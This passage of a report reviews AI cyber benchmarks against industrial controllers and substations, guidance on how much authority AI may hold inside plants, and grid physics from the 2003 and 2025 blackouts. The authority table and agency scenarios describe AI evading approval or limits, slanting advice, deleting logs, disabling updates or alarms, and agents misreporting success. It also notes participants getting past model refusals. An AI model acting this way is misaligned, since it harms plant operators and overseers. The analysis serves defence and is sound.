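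The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 86.4 per cent of the tasks overall. Without specialised tools, it solved about 96 per cent of the file tasks but only 60 per cent of the live ones. When the researchers gave it tools made for substation protocols, its score on the live tasks rose to 98 per cent. With the same tools, the score of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), rose from 25.5 to 82.4 per cent.

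Much of the difficulty therefore came from a lack of suitable tools. This is a weak barrier, because someone has to build such tools only once and attackers already use AI to write scripts for industrial controllers. However, Keppler and colleagues found that the models struggled most when making a specific change to a device, for instance because they tried to alter read-only values.

Opening a circuit breaker in CritBench only changes a value in a program. It doesn't interrupt any current, cause neighbouring relays to react or raise an alarm in a control room. Real relays also run their manufacturers' own software, which may behave differently from the emulated version. The benchmark is therefore useful for judging whether a model understands substation equipment, but it cannot show whether the model could cause a blackout.

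### Why an accepted command is not yet physical harm

An intruder could get the controller of the refinery furnace from the first section to accept a new value without damaging the furnace. The value may have nothing to do with the furnace. If it concerns the fuel valve, the controller may overwrite it in its next cycle. If the valve moves, the oil heats up gradually, and the control loop pushes the temperature back towards its target. An operator or the safety instrumented system may also step in. Even if the furnace runs too hot for half a minute, it may not be damaged.

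Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that engineering knowledge is scarcer than access. Sending commands to controllers has been easy for years, but learning which commands will break a particular machine takes years of work in the industry. This would explain why attackers who understood refrigeration destroyed compressors at an Israeli food plant while other would-be saboteurs achieved nothing. If AI can supply this knowledge, it removes one of the main reasons that destructive attacks are rare.

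*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) is the most direct test so far of what AI systems can do against industrial networks. It connected four real commercial controllers (PLCs) to computer simulations of four processes involving liquid and heat, ranging from a single tank to four linked tanks. Five AI models attempted each of the 16 combinations of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

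In each run, the agent had a network connection to the controller, a description of the process and an abnormal state to bring about, such as an overfull tank. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values mattered. It could take up to 100 actions within an hour. The researchers counted a disturbance if the process stayed beyond a warning level for 5 seconds, and a success if it stayed in the full target state for 30 seconds. They judged both from independent recordings, so an agent could not score by wrongly reporting success.

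| Stage of the attack | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | |
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 | 49 |
| Obtained a valid reading | 142 | 49 |
| Had a command accepted | 141 | 1 |
| Had a command accepted that was linked to the process | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the target state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

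The agents failed mainly at two points. In 98 runs they never obtained a valid reading, mostly because they could not work out how to communicate with two of the four controllers. In another 62 runs they sent a command linked to the process but did not keep the process in the target state, and in 22 of those they never caused even a 5-second disturbance. Counting a run as a success once the controller accepted such a command would have given 141 successes, nearly twice the true number.

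Communication was the easier obstacle to remove. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the physical controllers with a software version that used one common protocol, all 60 runs got as far as a command linked to the process. Only 30 of them sustained the target state, about the same proportion as among the physical-controller runs that got that far. An unusual protocol can slow an agent down, but operators should not rely on it for protection.

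The physical obstacle was greater with the four linked tanks, where a change to one tank affected the others. Once the agents had sent a relevant command, they succeeded in only 11 of 33 runs with the linked tanks, compared with 25 of 34 with the single tank. More detailed readings from the process also helped the agents, raising the number of successes from 38 to 57 in 90 matched runs. An intruder who can also watch a plant's live data is therefore more dangerous than one who can only send commands.

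The overall success rate was 31 per cent, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79 per cent), while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 (19 per cent). An attacker would choose the best model available, so the average understates the risk. GPT-5.5 sent a relevant command in 40 runs and succeeded in 38 of them. The researchers did not test any GPT-6 model.

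This seriously challenges the idea that a lack of engineering knowledge will keep holding attackers back. Zhou and colleagues conclude that capable agents can now recover some of that knowledge by interacting with the equipment. However, their agents did not need all of it, because the researchers had already chosen the abnormal state. A real attacker has to work out which state would damage a particular plant and whether it is reachable.

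The agents could also try a change, watch the process and try again without an operator intervening. The researchers had deliberately set up the controllers to accept changes, and the protective logic was part of the control program, whereas refineries normally keep it in a separate system. The study covered one controller at a time and did not measure damage to equipment. It is good evidence that AI can push an unfamiliar process out of its normal range when nobody intervenes, but it does not show that AI could wreck a refinery unit.

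### Planning an attack and helping a person

Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to particular objectives, but not to carry them out. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 required a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models did so in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2 per cent.

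Frenos did not name the models, so this spread in scores is hard to interpret. The low-scoring models could have been less capable, or they could have refused to help. The difference matters because weak models will improve, while refusals would show that safeguards were working. Frenos has a commercial interest in the threat, although its chief technology officer pointed out that the setup was fairly simple and that better software around the models could have raised their scores.

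A sound plan can still fail because someone has changed a password, a network diagram is out of date or an operator notices something odd. Good plans would save an experienced team time and might help a less experienced one see what it had overlooked. But the Frenos results alone are not enough to answer any of the three questions, because each also depends on whether the plan works in practice.

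To measure uplift, testers have to compare people who have AI with people who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind, which AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with access to AI. The challenges covered general computer systems and networks, so the study did not test industrial attacks.

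AI made no statistically significant difference to most measures of whether people completed an entire attack. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest one, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant either. Novices gained most at the beginning, which suggests that AI helped them more with getting started than with the later steps.

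A result that is not statistically significant does not mean that AI had no effect. With about 78 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points on a challenge that half of them completed. Comparisons among novices alone were even less precise because they involved fewer people. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for the models it used, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

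The models' safeguards were also active, and half of the participants with AI access had a request refused. Of those participants, 40 per cent needed at least three follow-ups. An attacker with an unrestricted model would avoid these delays.

The trial is also the most dated evidence here. Its models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and participants had to carry out the attacks themselves with the AI's advice, whereas the models in the Zero Energy test did all the work. A novice who could direct such an agent would not need to master the steps where RAND's participants got stuck, so the trial's small effects are no reason to expect small effects from the agents of late 2026. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

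### Applying the results to a real site

The tests differ most in how much access they gave the AI and in what stood in its way.

| Test | Question it bears on | Where the AI started | What opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Taking over an office network | Connected to the network, without an account | Automatic security software |
| Cooling Tower | Office network and controller | Already inside a small network | No active defences |
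| CritBench | Using substation equipment | Files, recordings or an emulated device | No defenders |
| PLCBench | Using a controller and causing a physical effect | Connected to the controller | Control and protective logic |
| Frenos | Planning only | Information about the target | Nothing, since nobody carried out the plans |
| RAND trial | Helping a person attack general IT systems | A person with an AI assistant | Difficulty of the challenges and model refusals |

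Multiplying the success rates does not give a meaningful probability of a complete attack. Using 12 out of 12 for Zero Energy, 3 out of 10 for Cooling Tower and 75 out of 240 for PLCBench, the result is about 9 per cent, or 24 per cent with GPT-5.5's own PLCBench result. But the rates come from different models, Cooling Tower already includes an IT stage, and an attacker might be able to try more than once. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a person notices and intervenes.

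Starting from the site is more useful. If a contractor has left a controller open to the internet, an attacker begins roughly where the PLCBench agents began, and the Zero Energy result hardly matters. If the only way to the controllers is through an office network and a monitored gateway, the attacker must first gain the access that PLCBench gave its agents. The assumption that nobody will react for a while may be realistic at an unstaffed substation, but it would exaggerate the danger in a refinery control room, where operators watch the process day and night.

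A success proves that an ability exists, at least under the conditions of the test, while a failure shows only that one version of a model fell short with the tools, time and information it had. Mythos Preview went from no complete solutions of Cooling Tower to three within about a month, and GPT-5.1 went from 60 to 98 per cent on CritBench's live tasks without any change to the model. Operators choosing equipment that will stay in service for 20 years should therefore not base the choice on what AI failed to do in a 2026 test.

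The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a test against human defenders. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy included only automatic protection. For a refinery, the most informative experiment would combine a staffed control room, a simulated process and an independent safety system, and record whether the operators noticed the intrusion before the safety system had to act.

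## Deciding what authority to give AI inside a plant

The tests in the previous section measured AI that attacks a network from outside. Utilities and refineries are also adopting AI in their own plants, and they have to decide what to let it change.

### Current uses

Grid companies use AI more for planning than for running the grid. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 per cent of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their assets, but only 23 per cent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were wary of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that gives advice.

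Great Britain's grid operator, for example, has used forecasts of solar output from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that trains models on satellite images. AI can also estimate how much power a transmission line can safely carry. A line can carry more when wind cools it and less in hot, still air, but operators have traditionally relied on a fixed, cautious figure. A better estimate lets them send more cheap power down the same line. CSIS puts the cost of congested lines in the US at over $20 billion a year.

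CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, describes how plants use AI. Some controllers run small models that detect anomalies locally. Other models check control-room data for early signs of a fault, or predict when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models are mostly kept on the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Most AI close to the machinery is therefore much narrower than the agents that broke into AISI's cyber ranges. It doesn't make plans, though it can be wrong and attackers can tamper with it.

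AI that controls equipment directly is rarer. In early 2022, an AI system from Japan's Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days, and the refiner ENEOS has since used AI to run process units at its Kawasaki refinery. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. But Krans and Idzikowski (2026), who work for an automation company, write in *Agentic AI in OT* that most industrial agents still only monitor equipment and notify people. They add that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without rules from their employer. A company's official list of its AI systems may therefore be incomplete.

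### Five levels of authority

| What the AI may do | If it makes an error | If an attacker takes it over | If it pursues an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | It misses a fault | It leaks plant data, and a two-way connection may offer a route in | It leaves things out of its reports or looks for more access |
| Advise a person | Operators follow bad advice or tire of false alarms | It gives false advice at the worst moment | It slants its advice |
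| Act after approval | Someone approves a harmful change | It disguises a harmful change as a routine one | It splits a large change into harmless-looking steps |
| Act within fixed limits | The plant runs badly, but inside the limits | It holds the worst setting the limits allow | It does the same, and may look for ways around the limits |
| Act freely | It can do anything the equipment and its protection permit | The attacker controls everything the AI controls | It may also switch off alarms or delete logs |

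An AI's permissions determine how much authority it has, whatever its instructions say. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with US and other allied agencies, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Its owners thought of it as a patching tool, but its broad write access put it in the bottom row of the table.

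As an example of an unintended goal, the agencies say an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. In a refinery, an agent told to avoid shutdowns could similarly raise alarm thresholds.

Even read access is risky. The agents in PLCBench did better with more detailed readings, so an AI that leaks live data could help an attacker who has reached a controller by another route.

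Real faults are rare, so an AI that advises operators can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one reading in 1,000 comes from a machine that is about to fail, and the AI flags 99 per cent of those readings but also 1 per cent of the healthy ones. In 100,000 readings it would raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. With about ten in eleven alarms false, operators would soon stop checking them carefully.

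Operator approval similarly adds little if the operator's screen shows only the AI's own description of its proposed change. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors or what they can see and hear at the machine.

### An AI that adjusts a furnace

Suppose an AI adjusts the set point of the refinery furnace from the earlier example, normally 350 °C, to save fuel. The AI can send the control system only one number, the set point it requests. The figures here are illustrative, since real limits depend on the furnace and the oil.

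The control system accepts only set points between 345 and 355 °C, and the AI's account cannot alter those limits. A rate limit lets the set point move by at most 1 °C every 10 minutes. A separate safety instrumented system, with its own temperature sensor, cuts the fuel at 380 °C. Operators have a switch that disconnects the AI and returns the set point to 350 °C under the ordinary control loop, and they can also position the fuel valve by hand.

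If a software error makes the AI request 450 °C, the set point climbs to 355 °C over 50 minutes and stops there. An alarm on the rejected request would give the operators most of an hour to disconnect the AI. Without the limits, the furnace would heat up until the safety system cut the fuel at 380 °C. Cutting the fuel would protect the equipment, but the refinery would lose the furnace's output.

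| Failure | What stops or limits it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The AI requests 450 °C | Hard limits and rate limit | A rise of 5 °C |
| The AI keeps jumping between 345 and 355 °C | Rate limit | Slow drifts |
| The AI or its supplier goes offline | Manual fallback | Lost fuel savings |
| The AI holds 355 °C for weeks | Nothing automatic | Wasted fuel until someone notices |
| The ordinary sensor reads 40 °C too low | Independent trip at 380 °C | An unplanned shutdown |
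| The ordinary sensor reads 20 °C too low | Nothing automatic | Oil at 370 °C while the screen shows 350 °C |
| An attacker removes the limits from the control system | Independent trip at 380 °C | Any temperature below 380 °C |

Neither the hard limits nor the trip would respond to the sensor that reads 20 °C too low, because the set point looks normal and the true temperature stays below the trip point. An operator could catch the error by comparing the two sensors, but an alarm on the difference between them would catch it sooner.

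Setting the width of the permitted range means deciding how much harm to accept. Allowing 340 to 360 °C might save more fuel, but it would double how far a faulty or compromised AI could move the furnace from its normal setting. Whoever sets the range has to ask what would happen if the furnace stayed at either end for a month.

### One model at many sites

These protections apply to a single furnace. If many plants use the same AI, a fault that each plant could survive alone may reach all of them at once, and N-1 security does not cover that case.

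Suppose ten power plants of 500 megawatts each use AI, and the grid has 1,500 megawatts to spare, enough to cover the loss of three. Each plant's AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a shutdown on any given day. If the faults are independent, the chance of losing four or more plants on the same day is about 2 in a million. If every fault comes from something all ten share, such as a bad update, the plants all shut down together and the chance is 1 in 100, about 5,000 times as high. Each plant shuts down on one day in 100 in both cases, so operators couldn't tell them apart from a single plant's record.

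Ordinary software failed this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An attacker who took over a supplier's update system could cause a similar failure deliberately. AI could also fail this way because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same unfamiliar conditions. A heatwave unlike anything in the training data could cause errors in every copy in the region on the same afternoon. Lee, who heads Dragos, says a supplier could also fail in a market downturn, and its product could disappear overnight.

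Virtual power plants concentrate control by design, using software to coordinate rooftop solar panels, car chargers, thermostats and other small devices, sometimes millions of them. CSIS cites a US Department of Energy projection that they could meet 10 to 20 per cent of peak demand by 2030. A bad instruction from the software could change a lot of supply or demand at once.

AI that defends plants raises the same question. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* proposes one supervising agent for a fleet of small nuclear reactors, which Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues have tried only in simulation. The agent that looks for vulnerabilities has read-only access, and no agent may change the target system without explicit authorisation. Routing everything through one supervisor makes the agents easier to monitor, but an error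 in the supervisor could affect the analysis of every reactor, so the read-only access and the authorisation step matter more as the fleet grows.

Operators can reduce the risk from updates by installing them at a few sites first and keeping the previous version ready. This doesn't help with the heatwave, because it affects all the copies at the same time. Using several suppliers might help, unless their products are built on the same underlying model. Limits set in each plant's own control system work in both cases, as long as the AI supplier cannot change them remotely.

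### What the official guidance covers

In the December 2025 guidance, the agencies first ask operators to consider whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do. If operators go ahead, the agencies want them to test the system away from the live plant and ask suppliers where their products contain AI. Operators should be able to turn AI features off, and should ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection.

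Once the AI is in use, the agencies recommend sending plant data out to it so that it needs no standing connection into the plant. Operators should log the AI's actions under its own identity and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a person involved, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

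All of this is voluntary, and much of it leaves the hard decisions to the operator. The agencies give no figures for how accurate an AI must be before it may control equipment, or how quickly control must return to a person. They acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office IT, and that methods for explaining an AI's decisions may not be good enough for OT. They also set no limit on how many sites may depend on one model. An individual operator could hardly enforce one, because it may not know which other plants use the same product.

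The follow-up on AI agents, from May 2026, is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and increasing their autonomy in stages. They also say that a person should approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. This would seem to rule out an agent controlling the furnace, whereas the December document permits AI control with caution. But the May guidance covers IT environments and refers readers to the December document for governing AI in OT.

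NIST may eventually fill the gap. In April 2026 it announced a profile, or tailored set of risk management practices, for AI in critical infrastructure. The concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation among the subjects the profile should address, but contains no detailed practices yet.

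The newest official advice covers what to do after an agent has gone beyond its instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices, including preserving evidence, notifying the government and checking containment before the agent resumes work. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. Preserving evidence should come early because recovery can erase it, as happened to the controllers' logs at the smaller Polish heat and power plant.

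### The case for more automation

Caution also has drawbacks, because operators miss things and AI can find connections across systems that no one person watches. Krans and Idzikowski describe a new welder on a production line whose electrical noise makes a separate machine fail now and then. The explanation is in the data, but a person might take a long time to find it. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency estimate that AI, if companies adopted it fully, could save about 4.5 per cent of the energy that the three most energy-intensive US sectors will need in 2035. Some decisions are also too fast or too numerous for people to approve individually, such as adjustments to a million thermostats.

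Lee replies that companies must first be able to see what is happening in their plants and run them without AI. Many already cannot work out why something went wrong, and AI adds more decisions to reconstruct. Dragos found that industrial companies with comprehensive OT monitoring contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells that monitoring, and companies that buy it probably also spend more on staff and backups, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference.

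Speed is a convincing reason to let AI act without human approval in virtual power plants, where fixed limits must constrain it instead. It is a much weaker reason for the furnace, where the set point moves over tens of minutes. Waiting for an operator's approval would do little harm there, and the safety system already handles real emergencies without AI. Forecasts and line ratings can provide much of their benefit even if they are used only as advice.

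Staffing is harder to settle because a refinery that uses AI to run with fewer people saves money partly by cutting the people who would take over when the AI fails. Those who remain get less practice, and CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose their manual skills. A company can test whether a normal night shift can run the unit without the AI by switching it off during a quiet, planned period.

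## Working out what would happen to the grid

Disconnecting a power plant or a transmission line may cause no outage or black out tens of millions of people. The outcome depends largely on how the rest of the grid responds over the next seconds and minutes, which an attacker cannot fully control or predict.

### Balancing supply and demand

When a power plant suddenly disconnects, customers go on drawing the same amount of power. For the first few seconds the difference comes from the motion of the remaining generators. Their heavy rotors give up some of their energy and slow down, and the grid's frequency falls with them. Engineers estimate how fast the fall begins with this formula:

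initial rate of frequency change = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost, and S is the total rated capacity of the generators still running. The inertia constant, H, is how long, in seconds, the energy in the rotors could supply the generators' full rated output.

Suppose a 60 Hz system has 50 gigawatts (GW) of generators with an H of 4 seconds, and it loses 2 GW. The frequency starts to fall by 60 × 2 / (2 × 4 × 50) = 0.3 Hz per second. The stored energy gives the same answer, because the rotors hold 4 × 50 = 200 gigawatt-seconds and a 2 GW shortfall uses up 1 per cent of that energy each second. The energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so the rotors slow by about 0.5 per cent each second, which lowers the frequency by 0.3 Hz.

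If grid frequency strays too far from normal, turbine blades can vibrate until they break, so protective equipment disconnects generators before that happens. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives 57.5 Hz as the frequency at which this equipment acts. If nothing slowed the fall in frequency, the example grid would reach 57.5 Hz in about eight seconds and then start losing its remaining generators.

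Reserves normally stop the fall well before that. Some generators run below full output, and their controls open the steam, gas or water valves when the speed drops. Suppose these reserves rise steadily from zero to 2 GW over four seconds. The shortfall averages 1 GW over that time, so the frequency falls by 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 Hz and levels off at 59.4 Hz. Operators then bring in slower reserves to return it to 60 Hz.

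If the reserves took six seconds instead, the frequency would fall to 59.3 Hz after about three seconds. At roughly that level, North American grids begin automatic load shedding, in which relays cut off blocks of customers chosen in advance. By then the reserves would be covering a little over half of the loss, so cutting off 1 GW of demand would stop the fall. If the frequency keeps dropping, the relays disconnect more blocks. The rules in the 2004 report required each region to be able to shed at least 25 to 30 per cent of its demand this way.

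The same arithmetic applies to the ten AI-controlled power plants in the previous section, which shut down together after a bad update. On a grid supplying 50 GW, their shutdown would remove 5 GW with only 1.5 GW in reserve. The frequency would start falling at 0.75 Hz per second, and load shedding would have to cut off about 3.5 GW, or 7 per cent of demand. That is a serious outage, but well within what load shedding can handle, provided the reserves respond quickly and nothing else fails.

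Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics and normally add little or no inertia, so H tends to be lower on a grid that relies on them. Slides from NREL, a US government energy laboratory, give Spain's reported H on the day of its 2025 blackout as 2.3 seconds. With that value, the frequency would initially fall by 0.52 Hz per second after the 2 GW loss in the example.

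Larger grids are better protected against frequency collapse. In 2003, a 1 GW mismatch between supply and demand in the interconnection that covers the eastern US and much of Canada changed the frequency by only about 0.03 Hz. Losing one or two large power plants there would be unlikely to cause a frequency collapse by itself.

### Security against a single failure

A grid with plenty of generation can still fail if the power cannot reach customers. For example, a town might draw 180 megawatts (MW) through three equal lines, each able to carry 100 MW. Normally each line carries 60 MW. If one trips, the other two carry 90 MW each and nobody loses power, so the network meets the N-1 rule. If a second trips, all 180 MW moves to the last line, which then trips too, and the town loses power.

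After the first loss, the town still has power, but the network is no longer N-1 secure. The North American rules in force in 2003 gave operators up to 30 minutes to prepare for the next failure. In this example, they could start 80 MW of generation in the town or, as a last resort, cut off 80 MW of demand. The two remaining lines would then carry 100 MW in total, and either could carry all of it if the other tripped.

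The N-1 rule works well for random breakdowns because two important components rarely fail within the same half hour. An attacker can disconnect both at once, leaving operators no time to adjust the grid after the first loss. Operators run a few parts of the grid to withstand two simultaneous losses, such as where two lines share a tower and one lightning strike could disable both.

A grid with 1,000 major components has 1,000 possible single failures and 499,500 possible pairs of failures, so operators cannot prepare equally well for all of them. Not every pair is dangerous, since two lines on opposite sides of a country may have little effect on each other.

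### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern US and Ontario lost power without any attack on the grid. The causes were overgrown trees, a software failure and poor preparation. At 3.05 p.m., the network in northern Ohio could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then three high-voltage lines touched trees and tripped one after another, although none was carrying more than its rated load.

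The local utility's alarm system had stopped working almost an hour before the first of these trips, so its operators did not see how quickly the network was weakening. A regional coordinator could have warned them, but its analysis software was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had fixed a fault in the software but forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on.

Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail. Just before 4.06 p.m. another large line tripped while heavily overloaded, and from then on the cascade moved too fast for anyone to stop.

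Protective relays helped the blackout spread. Many relays detect a short circuit by its high current and low voltage, but a badly overloaded line can produce similar readings. Fourteen important lines tripped for this reason in less than five minutes. The task force thought some might otherwise have stayed in service for 20 to 30 minutes, perhaps long enough for operators to act. One smaller line in Ohio had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating.

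With the direct routes gone, power for Detroit and Cleveland surged the long way round Lake Erie. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW, and about a second later 2,100 MW was flowing the other way. These swings pulled generators out of step with one another. By 4.13 p.m., more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

The north-east had by then separated from the rest of the interconnection and broken into islands, areas that had to balance supply and demand on their own. In most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces, generation and demand were close enough to balance, and the power stayed on. Ontario shed 7,800 MW of demand but was still supplying part of Michigan, and most of the province lost power. The island in western New York, by contrast, had too much generation for a time, and its frequency rose to 63.4 Hz, which tripped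 several nuclear reactors. About half of the area's demand still had power.

The cascade stopped because the surges weakened with distance, denser networks to the south and west absorbed them, and the tripped lines cut off the failing area from its neighbours. About 90 per cent of the interconnection, measured by demand, was unaffected.

The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron early enough might have prevented the blackout. That is about 2 per cent of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. But operators would have had to black out part of two cities deliberately, without the alarms that would have shown them why it was necessary. An attacker who disabled a control room's alarms could put operators in the same position. Disabling the alarms would not cut off anyone's power by itself. The alarm failure in Ohio mattered because lines were failing at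 the same time.

Some of the grid's weaknesses in 2003 are less common now. US reliability rules were largely voluntary then, and Congress passed a law in 2005 to make them enforceable.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because voltage rose too high, not because lines were overloaded. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe. ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun.

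Operators have to balance supply and demand and also keep voltage within limits across the grid. They control voltage by managing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers it. A lightly loaded line produces reactive power, while a heavily loaded one absorbs it. Power plants can produce or absorb it, but they mostly affect the voltage nearby.

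*Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains why Spain was vulnerable that day. Wind and solar supplied about 70 per cent of its generation, and Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they did less to hold the voltage down when their output fell. Only ten conventional plants were actively controlling voltage, and few of them were in the south, where much of the solar power was. ENTSO-E found that some conventional plants also fell short of the required response.

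In the half hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth between regions. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting ten high-voltage lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, so voltage rose. Operators had equipment that could absorb reactive power, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
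| 12:32:57 | A transformer in southern Spain tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnected |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnected |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding started |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary alternating-current lines to France tripped |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected |

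Each generator that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage and tripped more generators. Counting smaller losses in the preceding minute, the grid lost more than 2.5 GW in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Bialek puts the total eventually lost at more than 30 GW.

Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Bialek explains that it raised the voltage further, because the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power and loading the lines. The frequency formula would not have predicted this blackout. Frequency fell only after generators had begun to disconnect, and the expert panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

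Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that the accumulated events went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. This may well be true, but the company has an interest in saying so. In April 2026, Spain's regulator opened a case against it over alleged "very serious" infringements, and pursued power companies over lesser ones. According to the trade site Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning had shown that the system was N-1 secure. A grid can therefore pass the N-1 test and still be close to collapse for a reason the test does not cover.

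### Outages that end when breakers close

Most of the equipment survived both blackouts because relays and generator protection disconnected it in time, so crews could restore power mainly by restarting generators and closing breakers. Portugal had its grid back within about 12 hours and Spain within 16. In 2003, parts of the US waited four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Even an undamaged grid takes time to restore after a complete collapse, because it needs a black start.

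The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused a smaller outage of the same kind. Power returned within hours, but the control centres took far longer to recover.

If an attack destroys large equipment, closing the breakers is not enough to restore power. Large transformers are the main concern because manufacturers build many of them to order, and they can weigh hundreds of tonnes. In mid-2025, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks (about two and three-quarter years) for the units that connect power plants to the grid. The International Energy Agency reported that year that the largest transformers could take up to four years.

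The outage would usually be much shorter than the delivery time for a new transformer. Utilities keep some spares, can sometimes repair or borrow a transformer, and can send power by other routes. Under the N-1 rule, the permanent loss of one transformer should not leave anyone without power, though it removes the margin for the next failure.

Losing several transformers in one place could mean months of rationing. Suppose the town that needs 180 MW gets its power through three 100 MW transformers, and two are destroyed. The third could still carry 100 MW if the utility first disconnected enough customers to avoid overloading it. The utility could then rotate the outages so that each customer had power for about 13 hours a day until it found a replacement. Shops, factories and water pumps would have to work around the schedule.

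An attack that only opens breakers, or that triggers protection systems that work correctly, is likely to cause an outage lasting hours or days, no matter how many people lose power. To leave an area without full power for months, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that the utility cannot quickly replace or bypass.

### What makes a disturbance more serious

The three-line town shows how much the result depends on conditions at the time. Each row below changes one thing in the original example.

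| Condition | After one line trips | After a second line trips |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 MW on each of two lines; power stays on | 180 MW on one line; it trips |
| Hot, still day that cuts each line's capacity to 85 MW | 90 MW on each of two lines; both are overloaded | The last line cannot carry the load |
| Mild night with demand of 90 MW | 45 MW on each of two lines | 90 MW on one line; power stays on |
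| A fourth line | 60 MW on each of three lines | 90 MW on each of two lines; power stays on |
| Operators start 80 MW of local generation after the first trip | 50 MW on each of two lines | 100 MW on one line; power just stays on |

Hot weather strains a grid because air conditioning raises demand while the lines can carry less. Severe cold can also raise demand sharply and disable power plants. An intruder who already has access to a grid's controls could wait for such a day. But both of these blackouts happened in fairly ordinary weather. Ohio was warm but had handled higher demand earlier that summer, and Spain was mild and sunny. Low demand is also dangerous because lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

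Reserves help only if they are the right kind and in the right place. A power plant 500 kilometres away can help restore frequency but can do little for a local voltage problem. In 2003, operators in the north-eastern states had prepared extra reactive power for the afternoon peak, which helped cushion their areas against the swings.

Operators can do a lot to limit a disturbance that develops slowly. In Ohio they had roughly an hour between the first tree contact and the final trip, and disconnecting some customers in time might have prevented the blackout. In Spain, less than half a minute passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of the last link to France. Only automatic equipment could respond that quickly, and much of it was set up to respond to falling frequency rather than rising voltage.

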